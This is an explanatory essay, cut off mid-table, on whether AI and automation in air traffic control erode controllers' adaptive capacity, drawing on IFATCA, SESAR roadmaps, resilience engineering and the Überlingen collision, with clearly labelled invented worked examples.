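# Human-AI teaming in air traffic control: adaptive capacity and the risk of designing out the controller

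## What controllers do and what adaptive capacity means

Air traffic control keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them through the airspace without needless delay. Licensed controllers do this by radio, from airport towers and from control centres that may be hundreds of miles from the aircraft. On most days the traffic roughly follows the plan, but sometimes a storm blocks a route or a radio fails, and controllers have to rework the plan while the aircraft keep flying. Researchers in resilience engineering, a branch of safety research on how people and equipment cope with disturbances, call this ability adaptive capacity. Some in the profession fear that artificial intelligence will erode it, and the controllers' international federation, IFATCA, warned in *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024) that AI may reduce the control people now have.

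### One flight through a sector

Air traffic control providers divide airspace into sectors, blocks with a floor, a ceiling and boundaries on the map. One controller or a small team is responsible for each. Procter and Rouncefield (2026), in *Trust & Air Traffic Control*, observed the work in two UK operations rooms. One person there controls the aircraft in a sector, and another, the planner, arranges how aircraft pass between neighbouring sectors. Controllers there must qualify on a sector before working it, and must then control for at least 14 hours a month to stay qualified.

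An airliner might have to enter a sector at 30,000 feet and leave it at 34,000. Before it arrives, controllers in this sector and the previous one agree where and at what level it will be handed over, which they call coordination. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) describes the five-month basic course in which NATS, the main UK provider, teaches recruits this and other skills. The planner also looks ahead for problems inside the sector and sees that another aircraft, level at 32,000 feet, will cross the airliner's track at about the time the airliner climbs through that height.

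A conflict is a predicted breach of the separation minimum. En route, the minimum is commonly 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either is enough, so one aircraft may pass directly over another if they are 1,000 feet apart vertically.

When the pilot calls on the sector's frequency, the controller could stop the climb at 31,000 feet until the other aircraft has gone by, or turn the other aircraft so that it passes behind. She could also clear the airliner all the way to 34,000 feet now and plan to turn it two minutes later, but NATS trains its recruits out of that habit. As Carvell and colleagues explain, recruits are taught to aim for instructions that keep aircraft separated even if no further instruction follows. If the climb depended on a later turn, a blocked frequency would leave the two aircraft converging. A climb to 31,000 feet keeps them separated without another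 instruction, so she clears the airliner to that level, listens to the pilot read the instruction back, watches the crossing, and then clears the rest of the climb. Near the boundary she tells the pilot to change to the next sector's frequency, at the agreed point and level. A dozen other flights may be at other stages of the same sequence.

Software helps with parts of this. Current tools predict flight paths and flag potential conflicts, but according to Carvell and colleagues, they do not suggest how to resolve them, and no system in operation makes that decision. The closest system they found, a EUROCONTROL prototype named ARGOS, runs on hand-built rules and is not yet in service. Procter and Rouncefield found controllers checking one tool against another and remembering the unusual cases in which a particular tool is misleading. Conflict detection, for instance, relies on the clearances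 that controllers have issued, so its forecasts are less accurate when an aircraft departs from its clearance.

### Tactical control and flow management

Everything the controller did for that airliner was tactical control: instructing aircraft that are in the sector now so that they stay separated. Flow management happens earlier, hours or even days ahead, and deals in numbers of flights. Its staff hold departures on the ground, spread out arrivals and send whole streams of traffic another way. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, defines the service by two aims, which SKYbrary's *Air Traffic Flow Management (ATFM)* reproduces: use the available control capacity as fully as possible, and keep the volume of traffic compatible with the capacity that the authorities have declared. (SKYbrary is an online reference work on aviation safety.)

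Flow managers and controllers depend on each other, but neither can do the other's work. A flow manager cannot separate two aircraft that are four minutes apart, and once thirty flights are on their way to a controller's sector, she cannot thin out the schedule. Holding departures does not affect aircraft already in the air, so when conditions change suddenly, controllers must temporarily handle traffic that was planned for better conditions.

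### Adaptive capacity

David Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University and one of the founders of resilience engineering, defines adaptive capacity as a potential to adjust patterns of activity to future changes and disruptions, one that exists before it is needed (Woods, 2019). Erik Hollnagel, who co-edited the field's first major volume, describes resilience as the ability to adjust before, during and after a disturbance. Woltjer, a human-factors researcher, and Laursen, a working controller, apply this description to air traffic control in *Building Adaptive Capacity* (2021), published in EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, HindSight. In their example, a controller who feeds aircraft to an approach unit normally fine-tunes the gaps between them. When the approach sector has too many aircraft, she stops optimising gaps and delays traffic with lower speeds, longer routes and holding patterns.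 She changes both her goal and her method without anyone having to redesign the system.

Much of this capacity comes from how controllers work together. The controllers Procter and Rouncefield observed kept track of how busy their colleagues were and adjusted their own controlling to suit. They used shortcuts with experienced colleagues, but worked more formally and made their intentions clear with newly qualified ones. This is the reason for the term "joint cognitive system", which treats people, procedures and technology as one unit and judges the performance of the whole.

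Adaptive capacity is hard to measure because it is a potential. A quiet shift looks the same whether or not the controllers could have handled a crisis, and skilled people make hard work look easy, which Woods calls the law of fluency. Some evidence comes from a case study of a procedural change in UK air traffic control. *A very temporary operating instruction* traced the unexpected effects of a rule meant to stop aircraft from straying off their assigned levels. It found that controllers' normal work already included adaptations that were a source of safety, and that the change had conflicted with them. One case cannot show how common such conflicts are, but it does show that a sensible-looking improvement can interfere with a source of safety that appears in no procedure.

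### A thunderstorm over half a sector

Suppose a sector has a declared capacity of 36 aircraft an hour, and 28 are due in the next hour. (All figures in this example are invented.) A line of thunderstorms drifts across the sector's western half. Pilots ask to fly around the storms, and the traffic crowds into the eastern half.

The controller's degrees of freedom are the actions still open to her at a given moment. For example, two aircraft in the eastern half are on a collision course at the same level, one flying north and the other south. In clear weather she could turn either one east or west, or have either one climb or descend, which gives her eight options. The storm rules out the two turns west, and diverted traffic fills the level above, which rules out both climbs. A turn east would take an aircraft over the boundary, which requires the neighbouring sector's consent. She can order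 only the two descents on her own authority.

The idea goes back to Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial safety at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, observed that every job leaves people some choice about how and when to do things, because the writer of an instruction cannot foresee local conditions. This is why civil servants can strike by following their rules exactly. Equipment can also limit controllers' options, even in good weather. Woltjer and Laursen describe a control system that uses an aircraft's calculated flight profile to determine which sectors see it on their screens. If the aircraft departs from that profile, a sector it affects may not see it, and controllers find it cumbersome to offer the most efficient path. The system was ordinary software without machine learning, and the effect came from a design decision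 made years earlier.

A buffer is a spare resource that absorbs a disturbance. A sector with 28 aircraft due in an hour and a declared capacity of 36 has eight places free only if the whole sector is usable. If only the eastern half is usable and it can take 20 aircraft an hour, the sector is eight over capacity. Spare capacity therefore has to be measured against present conditions. *Lesson 5*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration's training material, describes an airport's operational capacity as a number that can change several times a day. Other buffers may still be available. A supervisor can split the sector and give half to a second controller, if someone with the right qualification is on shift and free, and neighbouring sectors can take some of the traffic. Judging by the incidents that Woods summarises, firefighters follow a rule that also applies here. A commander who asks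 for reinforcements only once the need is certain has asked too late, so good commanders avoid committing everyone at once.

Margin is the distance between present operation and the point at which control is lost, and for the two converging aircraft it comes out in minutes. Let each fly at 450 knots, with 65 nautical miles between them. They close at 900 knots, or 15 miles a minute. Sixty miles of closing bring them to the 5-mile minimum:

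$$t = \frac{65 - 5}{15} = 4 \text{ minutes}$$

If the controller needs half a minute to notice and speak, and the descent through 1,000 feet takes another minute, she has two and a half minutes to spare before even the right instruction would come too late. She can gain time by drawing on other resources, for instance by asking the neighbouring controller to accept two other flights so that she can attend to this pair.

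For the sector as a whole, Woods (2018), in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness*, proposes comparing the remaining capacity to manoeuvre with how much present and coming demands will need. When none remains, the system is saturated. Performance may then collapse suddenly, which Woods calls brittleness. The comparison is sensible, but the paper gives no unit for it, so anyone applying it to a sector would first have to decide how to add up open flight levels, free colleagues and spare minutes.

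Woods also describes three ways such collapses happen, and the storm can illustrate each. Requests for new routes may arrive faster than the controller can answer them. Controllers in two neighbouring sectors may each send traffic into the other's clear air, which helps locally but makes the joint problem worse. Or controllers may keep steering aircraft towards a gap in the clouds that has since closed.

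Margins also shrink when there is no storm. Rasmussen argued that management pressure for efficiency and people's natural tendency to seek less effort move an organisation towards the boundary of acceptable performance. Each step looks harmless because there are several layers of defence, and breaching one has no visible effect. He drew on accidents such as Chernobyl and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge, where people in separate departments had each made locally reasonable decisions. We can learn little from these after-the-fact analyses about how many organisations drifted the same way but stopped in time, or how fast a control room would drift.

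### Situational and fundamental surprise

*Surprise Theory*, a paper on infrastructure, separates normal variation from two kinds of surprise according to which beliefs need correcting. If a storm line is forecast to stay north of the sector but turns south, the controllers face a situational surprise. They were wrong about this storm, but they know storms turn and have procedures and experience for handling it.

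Now suppose that the weather display has been showing the clouds where they were ten minutes ago, and that nobody in the room knew it could lag. Every route the controllers worked out from the display was wrong, and a new forecast will not help, because they misunderstand how the display works. This is a fundamental surprise because it also shows that the model behind their plan was false. Rarity has little to do with whether a surprise is fundamental, since even the worst storm in thirty years can be situational.

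People can prepare specifically for situational surprises, with forecasts, drills and software. *Fundamental On Situational Surprise* points out that fundamental surprises cannot, by definition, be anticipated, and nobody knows what to monitor for. People have to rely on general resources such as time, spare staff and options that are still open. The case study examined an incident in which both kinds of surprise occurred together. The explanation that a component had failed developed first, and the study lists such timing among the factors that shaped what people learned. In the example, a controller who hears "the display froze" may restart it and carry on, still trusting the picture.

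### Why declared capacity stays below a good day's best

Flow managers need a capacity figure before they know the day's conditions. SKYbrary's *ATM Sector Management* defines declared capacity as the number of aircraft entering a piece of airspace in a given time that controllers can serve during normal activities, taking into account weather, staff, equipment and anything else that affects the controller's workload. An experienced controller with smooth traffic, clear skies and working equipment could handle more, but a limit set at that level would be too high whenever one of those conditions was missing.

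Another reason for the gap is that possible conflicts increase faster than traffic. Ten aircraft in a sector make 45 pairs that could in principle conflict, and fifteen make 105. Most pairs never come near each other, but a storm that squeezes traffic into less space brings more of them close together. Aircraft also arrive in bunches, so 36 an hour does not mean one every hundred seconds. Setting the number too low causes delay, but setting it too high is worse because it can overload the controller when more aircraft are already on their way. The definition does not specify the size of the gap. Treating the gap as a buffer against surprise is an interpretation from resilience engineering, though it fits the way the number works.

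The gap is always under pressure to shrink. SKYbrary's *Capacity Management* describes a natural drive to extend capacity so that fewer restrictions fall on aircraft, which is an example of Rasmussen's efficiency pressure. Better tools can justify part of the increase. Woltjer and Laursen credit conflict detection and improved trajectory prediction with more precise management of separation margins, but they warn that technology which optimises the flow may reduce the margins of everyday work. Rasmussen thought that operating close to a boundary everyone can see may be safer than keeping the largest possible margin, because he expected people under pressure to use up excessive margins in unpredictable ways. If a sector raises its capacity figure from 36 to 40 because of better forecasts, the new figure may be entirely right for ordinary days, but controllers will have four more aircraft to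 find room for when the western half closes.

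## The argument that AI can remove the controller's room to act

Giving part of a controller's job to a machine changes more than raising a sector's capacity figure, which uses up some of her spare room but leaves her doing the whole job. Laursen, Smoker and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing the gap between designers and users*, argue that aviation technology often delivers less than its makers promise. Designers expect controllers and pilots to take over when conditions become abnormal, but their designs take away what people need to do so. All five authors belong to IFATCA's working group on joint cognitive systems, and several are controllers. IFATCA reprinted the argument, lightly edited, in its 2024 guidance and followed it with a chapter on AI.

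### From cost savings to a controller who cannot intervene

The core of the argument is short, and it runs in five steps:

1. Employers and designers want lower costs and more reliable performance. Automation promises both, since it leaves fewer people to pay and train. These goals compete with others, such as giving operators a satisfying job.
2. Designers reassign the work. Machines take over routine tasks, while people keep the rare and complex ones or lose some of their authority to act.
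3. People's degrees of freedom, buffers and margins shrink.
4. The controller grows more distant from the system.
5. Something happens that the designers did not foresee, and nobody is able to intervene.

Suppose that, in the sector from the thunderstorm example, software now separates the aircraft in clear weather. It works well, so the provider raises the declared capacity from 36 aircraft an hour to 45 and has one controller supervise two such sectors. For months nothing goes wrong. Then a storm closes the western half, and the software, which has never handled a similar closure, hands the traffic back to the controller. The sector is fuller than it used to be, the colleague who could have taken half of the traffic no longer works there, and the controller has not turned an aircraft all morning. Each decision that led to this looked sensible, as in the industrial accidents Rasmussen analysed.

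In 2022, the first step of the argument was that managerial and humanistic values conflict. In the 2024 version, IFATCA claims only that they may be in tension, which is easier to defend because a tool that relieved an overloaded controller could serve both sets of values.

In the last step of the argument, Laursen and colleagues write that if designers could eliminate surprises, they could also remove people from real-time control. But eliminating surprises would take complete knowledge of what might happen, which nobody has, so they conclude that people must stay actively involved. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice, in 2018 and 2019. In their account, Boeing's management assumed that its designers could foresee every uncertainty, and kept the pilots out of the loop. The crashes illustrate how dangerous a designer's wrong assumption becomes when operators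 do not know what the software is doing. But they involved conventional software and pilots, so they support the argument about AI and controllers only by analogy.

### Fitts, Bainbridge and Boy

Most of this argument predates AI. IFATCA cites a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control in which the American psychologist Paul Fitts compared what people and machines do well. Fitts counted flexibility among the main advantages of having people in the system and recommended that future controllers have active tasks. He also anticipated that operators' skills could decay.

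Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) is the classic statement of the problem. Designers who consider operators unreliable and inefficient try to eliminate them. But designers make mistakes too, and their assumptions can cause major problems once the system is running. They also leave the operator with whatever tasks they failed to automate, which is known as the left-over strategy. These tasks are the hardest, even though the designers did not trust the operator with the easy ones.

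Another of Bainbridge's ironies is that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training. The better the automation, the less often operators have to step in, and the less practice they get. Spending more on training would then reduce the savings that motivated the design.

Rasmussen and his colleague Goodstein described the operator's remaining role more favourably. According to Laursen and colleagues, the two wanted to keep people in the system to complete the design by adapting to situations the designers never anticipated. On this view, leaving some work to the operator is normal, but it becomes a problem when designers rely on operators to finish the design without giving them the information, practice or time to do it.

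Part of the remedy comes from Guy Boy, an engineer and author of *Human-Systems Integration* (2020), who distinguishes three approaches to design. Substitution replaces a human function with a machine function. Amplification uses the machine to strengthen something the person still does. In speculation, designers use machines to extend people's abilities and expect new human functions to emerge that nobody has identified yet.

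Laursen and colleagues take the term "smart integration" from him, and use it for design that accepts complexity and strengthens people's ability to respond to it. They contrast it with a reductionist view, which tries to remove complexity by reducing or eliminating the human role. This distinction is hard to apply to an actual tool. Software that shows a controller five workable ways to separate two aircraft seems to widen her choice, but she may not have time to read them all. IFATCA's guidance accepts that a single answer may sometimes be best and warns that several can overload a controller, whose own rule in heavy traffic is to keep things simple.

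### SESAR's levels of automation

SESAR, the European Union's programme for modernising air traffic management, ranks automation by level. The highest level in the 2020 version of its table is full automation of a sequence of actions. IFATCA objects that the table treats people and machines as separate performers and makes eliminating the operator the end goal. Designers would also have to predict every situation to reach the highest level. IFATCA therefore advises the industry to stop using automation levels and prefers the word "technology" to "automation".

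A scale can describe what machines do without recommending more of it, so the objection might seem unfair. But SESAR has since turned its levels into targets with dates. Its current plan, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), describes a controller of 2045 who is "performing only the tasks that are too complex for automation to handle". An appendix, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, has Europe operating at level 2 by 2035 and, for certain phases of flight, at level 4 by 2045. It gives the controller a different role at each level:

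| Level | Controller's role | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enhanced decision-maker | Automation shows the feasible options, and the controller makes every decision |
| 2 | Director | Automation proposes the best solution, and the controller improves it where necessary and has the final say |
| 3 | Supervisor | The controller decides which tasks or aircraft automation handles, and can override it |
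| 4 | Safeguarder | Automation runs by itself under the controller's supervision, and suggests a return to a lower level when it is about to leave its design limits |

Level 4 is close to the left-over strategy, but with an orderly handover. This improves on a system that simply stops, provided the system can detect when it is reaching its limits. The safeguard fails in a fundamental surprise. If the weather feed lags by ten minutes and nobody knows, the software will treat the sector as normal and offer no handover.

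The roadmap would also change what controllers know. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects automation to let them work across wider areas, and expects their competence to depend on how well they operate the system instead of on specific sectors. This would ease one bottleneck in the storm example, where the supervisor needed someone with the right sector qualification to take half the traffic. But Procter and Rouncefield found that controllers also need to know when their tools mislead them, and someone who covers a much larger area will have fewer chances to learn the local exceptions.

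### IFATCA's four-step procedure

In place of a scale, IFATCA offers a procedure for bringing new technology into an operations room.

The team first writes down why it wants the technology. It asks whether this is the right tool for the right problem, whether controllers will have enough information and control to meet their responsibilities, and how the team will handle surprises the technology creates.

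In step two, the team goes through ICAO's ten controller competencies, such as situational awareness, coordination and workload management. ICAO breaks each one down into elements. The team scores the technology's effect on every element from −2, a strong negative effect, to +2, a strong positive one. A tool that suggests how to resolve conflicts might score +2 for resolving conflicts and −1 for anticipating the future situation, because the controller no longer has to think ahead. (These scores are invented.)

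Step three is a cognitive task analysis, a study of how people think through a task. A human-factors specialist finds out which cues controllers notice, what resources they draw on, how they improvise and how they catch their own errors. Unlike the competency list, which describes the work according to the rules, this study covers how people actually do it. IFATCA wants the specialist to combine workshops, observation and simulation, because users do not always give a complete account.

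The team then tests the technology in realistic traffic, adding difficulties such as a heavy workload or bad weather until the system reaches its limit. IFATCA concedes that testing will miss some faults. Controllers often discover these after launch, and their workarounds become part of normal operations.

This procedure could well catch a tool that weakens a controller's skills or hides information from her. It is less able to protect buffers, because a tool could score well on every competency and management could still use it a year later to justify removing the second controller from the night shift. IFATCA also sets no score at which a project should stop.

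### Where IFATCA expects AI to help

IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026) identifies potential for AI in processing voice and images, and in prediction, where it can correlate huge amounts of data on weather and traffic flow. The group wants AI tools to act as assistants that improve information about weather, turbulence and the load on each sector, while controllers and supervisors keep charge of strategy and final decisions. It suspects that researchers expect too much of AI in the controller's core task of separating aircraft efficiently. In *The future of Air Traffic Management*, Baumgartner, who coordinates IFATCA's work with SESAR, similarly sees rapid progress in safety management, equipment maintenance and weather measurement, but thinks that separation may lag behind.

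Experienced people made these judgements, but they report no tests of them. The judgements are also slightly at odds with the five steps. Better prediction lets managers raise a sector's capacity, so even a tool of the kind IFATCA welcomes could shrink controllers' margins. The working group comes close to recognising this when it asks that safety assessments measure a tool's effect on adaptive capacity as well as on throughput and delay.

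### The case for giving machines more of the work

Relying on controllers has its own risks, because there are too few of them and demand keeps growing. Europe had nearly 11 million flights in 2019, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking expects about 16 million in 2050. Drones, air taxis and high-altitude aircraft will complicate traffic further. Russia's war against Ukraine has also reduced the airspace available to civil aviation in Europe by about a fifth.

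The traditional answer is to hire more controllers and split busy sectors. Miguel Villegas, who directs the training school of the Spanish provider Skyway, told the magazine of CANSO, the service providers' trade association, that the industry generally needs more controllers because it lost talent during the pandemic and traffic has grown. Splitting sectors works less well the further it goes, because every new boundary adds handovers for controllers to coordinate. Thales, which sells air traffic systems, claims in its article *European ATM Master Plan* that human controllers alone will not be able to manage the coming complexity.

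People also make mistakes. They tire on night shifts, lose concentration when little is happening, and differ in skill. Software applies the same method at any hour, and engineers who correct a fault can correct it everywhere. Thales promises that its AI recommendations will reduce human error. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's standard is that automation must handle situations at least as well as when a human is involved. If a system met that standard in both normal and abnormal conditions, insisting on a human decision would make flying less safe.

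Automation could even add to the buffers that Laursen and colleagues want to protect, which would have helped the controller in the storm. The SESAR Joint Undertaking plans for systems that resolve potential conflicts much earlier than today, giving controllers more time. Providers would also be able to adjust capacity within minutes and run services from another location when one site fails.

The same plan also estimates that every euro that providers and others invest in SESAR's technology will return 17 euros by 2050, or 53 if wider benefits to society are included, and that the whole programme could save up to 400 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. These forecasts come from a promoter of the technology and depend partly on systems that do not exist yet. But if they are even roughly right, keeping today's division of labour would be expensive.

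Supporters do not see this as a loss for controllers. In ENAV's *Interview with... Alain Siebert* (2025), published in the Italian provider's magazine, Siebert says that machines will do what can be automated, leaving professionals free for challenges that need human judgement. Bainbridge warned that much the same division of labour was a trap. Who is right depends on whether people can still exercise that judgement once machines do the rest.

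### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The strongest evidence for trusting the machine comes from a collision in which one crew obeyed a controller when it should not have. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system called TCAS, which works independently of controllers. When two aircraft with TCAS come dangerously close, their units coordinate so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend.

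That night a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board was flying from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Their paths crossed near Überlingen in southern Germany, where the control centre in Zurich was responsible for both. The BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, reconstructed the events in *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004). When the Tupolev's crew first called Zurich, both aircraft were already at 36,000 feet. More than four and a half minutes passed before the controller acted on the conflict.

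Fifty seconds before the collision, TCAS alerted both crews to traffic. Seven seconds later the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly, and they began to do so. By then TCAS was instructing the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was instructing them to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller repeated his instruction and told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. Both aircraft kept descending until they collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

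In the last seconds before the collision, TCAS gave the two aircraft correct, compatible instructions. The controller did not know what they were and wrongly gave the Tupolev's crew a conflicting one. Flexibility did not help the crew, who could have followed TCAS but followed the controller into the collision.

At the time of the Überlingen collision, the rules did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. The BFU found that the regulations on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* noted ambiguity in ICAO's own rules. ICAO later changed its procedures so that pilots follow a TCAS instruction even when it contradicts the controller. The change deliberately removed the choice that had led to 71 deaths. Removing options therefore does not always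 reduce safety, because a fixed rule protects two crews better than discretion when they have only seconds to coordinate their movements.

But much of what could have stopped the conflict earlier was missing. One controller was covering two workstations while his colleague rested, an arrangement the BFU found the company's management had tolerated for years during quiet periods at night. Maintenance work had also put the radar system into a reduced mode, without the usual visual warning of a conflict, and the main telephone lines were down. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and tried to call Zurich but could not get through. Controllers routinely separate two aircraft at the same level when they are paying attention to them and have minutes to act.

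So the collision also supports the third step, that organisations can let buffers disappear, though here no machine had taken over the controller's work. It is limited evidence about AI, because TCAS follows fixed rules to solve one narrow problem, separating nearby aircraft vertically in less than a minute. The collision is a good reason to give a machine authority over such a task, but a much weaker reason to let one reorganise thirty flights around a storm. The clash of instructions is more relevant to SESAR's plans. A level 3 supervisor can override automation when she understands something it does not account for, and in an emergency she and the pilots will need to know which instruction takes priority.

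### What evidence could settle

The first two steps can be checked from documents alone. SESAR's plan includes cost-efficiency among its aims, though it gives priority to safety and the environment. Its roadmap shifts work from people to machines.

The third step is an empirical claim, and Laursen and colleagues give no measurements for it. Some designs do reduce controllers' options, like the flight-profile system that Woltjer and Laursen described, but others would give controllers more time. The effect can also vary from hour to hour, and IFATCA itself expects automating simple tasks to help controllers when they are busy but harm them when they are not, by leaving them too little to do. The evidence therefore supports the claim that automation can take away room to act, but not that it generally does.

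The fourth step is partly true by definition, because a controller who supervises a machine is further from the controls than one who gives the instructions herself. It takes experiments to find out whether the supervising controller also loses her picture of the traffic, and how long she needs to rebuild it.

Surprises will happen, almost by definition, because a surprise is an event that the design did not foresee, and no design foresees everything. Whether people will be helpless when one happens is again an empirical question.

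Laursen and colleagues reason that designers could remove human control if they could eliminate surprise, and that people must stay because designers cannot eliminate it. This also does not follow. If a match is cancelled whenever it snows, it may still be cancelled on a day without snow because the pitch is flooded. Their conclusion requires the stronger claim that designers may remove human control only if they eliminate surprise. Controllers have imperfect knowledge too, so to defend that claim, Laursen and colleagues would have to show that people handle surprises better than machines do, and by enough to outweigh whatever machines do better the rest of the time.

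Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose that in a million hours of operation, controllers mishandle 10 routine conflicts and software mishandles 4. Surprises happen $n$ times in the same period. A controller who is actively controlling fails in 20% of them, and one who has only been supervising fails in 60%. The expected number of failures is then

$$F_{\text{active}} = 10 + 0.2n \qquad\text{and}\qquad F_{\text{supervising}} = 4 + 0.6n$$

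Automation and active control lead to the same number of failures when there are $n = 15$ surprises. With only 5 surprises, automation leads to 7 failures and active control to 11. Automation has fewer failures overall in this case even though it triples the failure rate in surprises, as Laursen and colleagues fear. With 30 surprises, automation leads to 22 failures and active control to 16. A fuller comparison would also weigh how bad each failure is, since a surprise may endanger a whole sector and a routine conflict usually endangers two aircraft. Neither side supplies such numbers, and without them we cannot use the general argument to judge whether a particular system is a good idea.

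AI may reduce routine errors further, but it may also leave controllers worse prepared for unusual situations. The SESAR Joint Undertaking expects to automate simple tasks without AI and to need AI for more complex ones. AI would then take over some of the demanding work that now keeps controllers in practice, and leave them with the rarer and stranger problems. IFATCA adds that machine-learning models depend heavily on their training data, that a solution built for one control unit may not work at a similar unit elsewhere, and that controllers may not be able to see how a model reached its answer. A model trained mostly on data from ordinary days may be weakest in unusual situations. IFATCA drew up its list from discussions, published research and its members' experience, so these are well-informed hypotheses that still need testing.

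Some of the federation's broader claims cannot be tested. IFATCA holds that automation can exist only where someone fully controls the context, and that humans and technology will always work together. By this standard, software that separated aircraft on its own for ten years would not have replaced anyone, because its designers would still belong to the joint system. This way of describing work gives no reason why the people who remain must include a licensed controller, as opposed to an engineer in an office.

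### Who is a reductionist, and who has an interest

IFATCA writes that many stakeholders, whom it does not name, promote a system that no longer needs human operators. Neither Siebert nor Thales proposes to remove all controllers. The SESAR Joint Undertaking writes about human-machine teaming and about empowering people to act flexibly, especially in abnormal situations. In its roadmap, it also promises to involve the workforce early in design, and some of the roadmap's commitments closely follow the wording of IFATCA's guidance.

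Still, the position IFATCA describes has a basis in the same plan, which has automation handling both normal and abnormal situations in certain phases of flight. This leaves it unclear when people would use their flexibility. Baumgartner finds the same ambiguity in successive editions since 2012. Some concepts remove the controller completely, some make her a kind of system manager, and others treat her as an essential member of a team.

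The label "reductionist" covers both eliminating the human role and reducing it. Hardly anyone in this debate openly defends eliminating it. If reducing it counts, the label applies to almost everyone who has automated a task, including the developers of the conflict-detection tools that controllers now rely on. The actual disagreement is about the narrower question of whether people who handle only what automation cannot will be ready when they are needed.

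Controllers have an interest in whether AI removes their room to act. Laursen and colleagues count job satisfaction among the benefits of their approach, and IFATCA lists resistance from operators who could "legitimately fear for their jobs" among the challenges of introducing AI. Baumgartner rejects the idea that controllers oppose all change. He writes that they deal with changes nearly every week and that, over the decades, new tools have seldom done what their makers promised them.

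This interest does not affect whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The gap in the logic would still be there if a manufacturer had written the paper, and Bainbridge's irony would be just as sound. The interest does matter where the argument relies on its authors' experience, such as the claim that technology often underperforms, because controllers may remember the failures better than the tools that worked without trouble. Thales wants to sell its systems, and the SESAR Joint Undertaking exists to promote modernisation, so their forecasts deserve the same caution. Jobs and safety also do not always go together, since a provider could keep every controller employed as a supervisor and still lose the skills that the federation wants to protect.

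The problem arises in practice in the second step of IFATCA's procedure, when someone has to score a tool's effect on each competency. Controllers and their trainers understand the competencies best, while designers understand the technology best. IFATCA warns that operators may be biased, especially if they do not support the tool, and suggests that human-factors engineers could help combine the two kinds of knowledge. A provider could also have controllers and designers score the tool separately before the trials, then check whose scores were closer to the results.

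## Experiments on controllers who must take over from automation

If the software that separates aircraft in a sector fails, the supervising controller has to work out what every flight is doing while they all keep moving. *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a report by a US National Research Council panel of human factors specialists, analysed this problem at the FAA's request. The panel supported further automation, but its central premise was that controllers must still be able to step in when the software fails, and even take over completely.

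### The recovery problem

Providers often automate to fit more flights into the same airspace. If they succeed, a sector holds more aircraft when something breaks, and the aircraft may be closer together. The traffic may also be more complex, because software can give each flight its own efficient route instead of sending most of them along the same few airways. The controller then has more to understand, and she may understand it more slowly because she has been watching instead of controlling and is out of practice. Closer spacing also gives her less time and fewer safe instructions to choose from. The National Research Council concluded that the safety consequences of a failure depend on how far the time available exceeds the time needed to recover.

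Automation can also have the opposite of some of these effects. Software that smooths out bunches of aircraft could raise a sector's capacity without making the traffic denser overall. A display that projects flight paths forward may help controllers understand the traffic, and a lower workload leaves them more attention for keeping track of it. The panel drew a graph in which more automation lengthens recovery and shortens the time available for it, but it called the recovery curve hypothetical. Its model showed the direction of each factor's effect but not the size.

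The effects of a failure also depend on when and how it happens. Losing radar at the busiest time of day is far worse than losing it at three in the morning. People notice a sudden failure but have no time to prepare for it, and they may miss a gradual one altogether. The crew of one cruise ship did not notice when its satellite navigation failed silently, and the ship drifted off course and ran aground near Nantucket because nobody was checking its position by other means. The lagging weather display in the earlier example would be just as hard to notice. Engineers also cannot list every cause of failure in advance. The panel doubted that any reliability analyst would have foreseen a construction worker cutting the power to New York's approach control facility with a digger.

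The panel ranked automated decision-making on a ten-level scale. At level 1 the computer offers no help, at level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto what it is about to do, and at level 10 it ignores the person. Higher levels by definition leave people fewer choices, so IFATCA's claim that automation shrinks the controller's choice of actions is trivially true of this scale. It matters more whether the controller needs the lost options when something goes wrong.

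The National Research Council recommended high levels of automation for tasks with little uncertainty or risk, such as transferring an aircraft to the next controller. For riskier tasks, it recommended that automation do no more than suggest a preferred action. Giving an instruction to an aircraft is riskier because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. Designers who wanted to automate more would have to prevent controllers from losing their vigilance, awareness, skills and teamwork, and ensure that controllers could recover from a failure. The council also advised that controllers carry out a suggested action themselves, by hand or by voice, so that they would consider it properly first. SESAR's level 2, at which the controller has the final say on each proposed solution, stays within the limit for riskier tasks, but levels 3 and 4 go beyond it.

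Most of the panel's recommendations on recovery were for research. It wanted experiments on how quickly and accurately people respond to improbable emergencies, models of recovery in dense airspace, and specialists to help develop and test recovery procedures. It also asked for models that predict the risk of a mid-air collision as aircraft fly closer together, so that authorities could judge tools that increase capacity.

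### An illustration with 206 seconds

Two aircraft are flying towards each other at the same level, 60 nautical miles apart, each at 480 knots. They close at 960 knots. The software that was separating them has just failed, and they will reach the 5-mile minimum in

$$t = \frac{60 - 5}{960} \times 3600 \approx 206 \text{ seconds}$$

The controller does not yet know that this pair is the problem. Suppose she needs 15 seconds per aircraft to rebuild her picture of the sector. With 10 aircraft she finishes in 150 seconds, with 56 seconds to spare, and she could finish in time with at most 13. If the automation had allowed the provider to put 18 aircraft in the sector, she would need 270 seconds and be about a minute too late.

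These figures are an illustration, and the 15 seconds is an assumption, not a measurement. The result is quite sensitive to it, as well as to the geometry of the conflict:

| Assumption changed | Seconds available | Seconds needed, 10 aircraft | Seconds needed, 18 aircraft |
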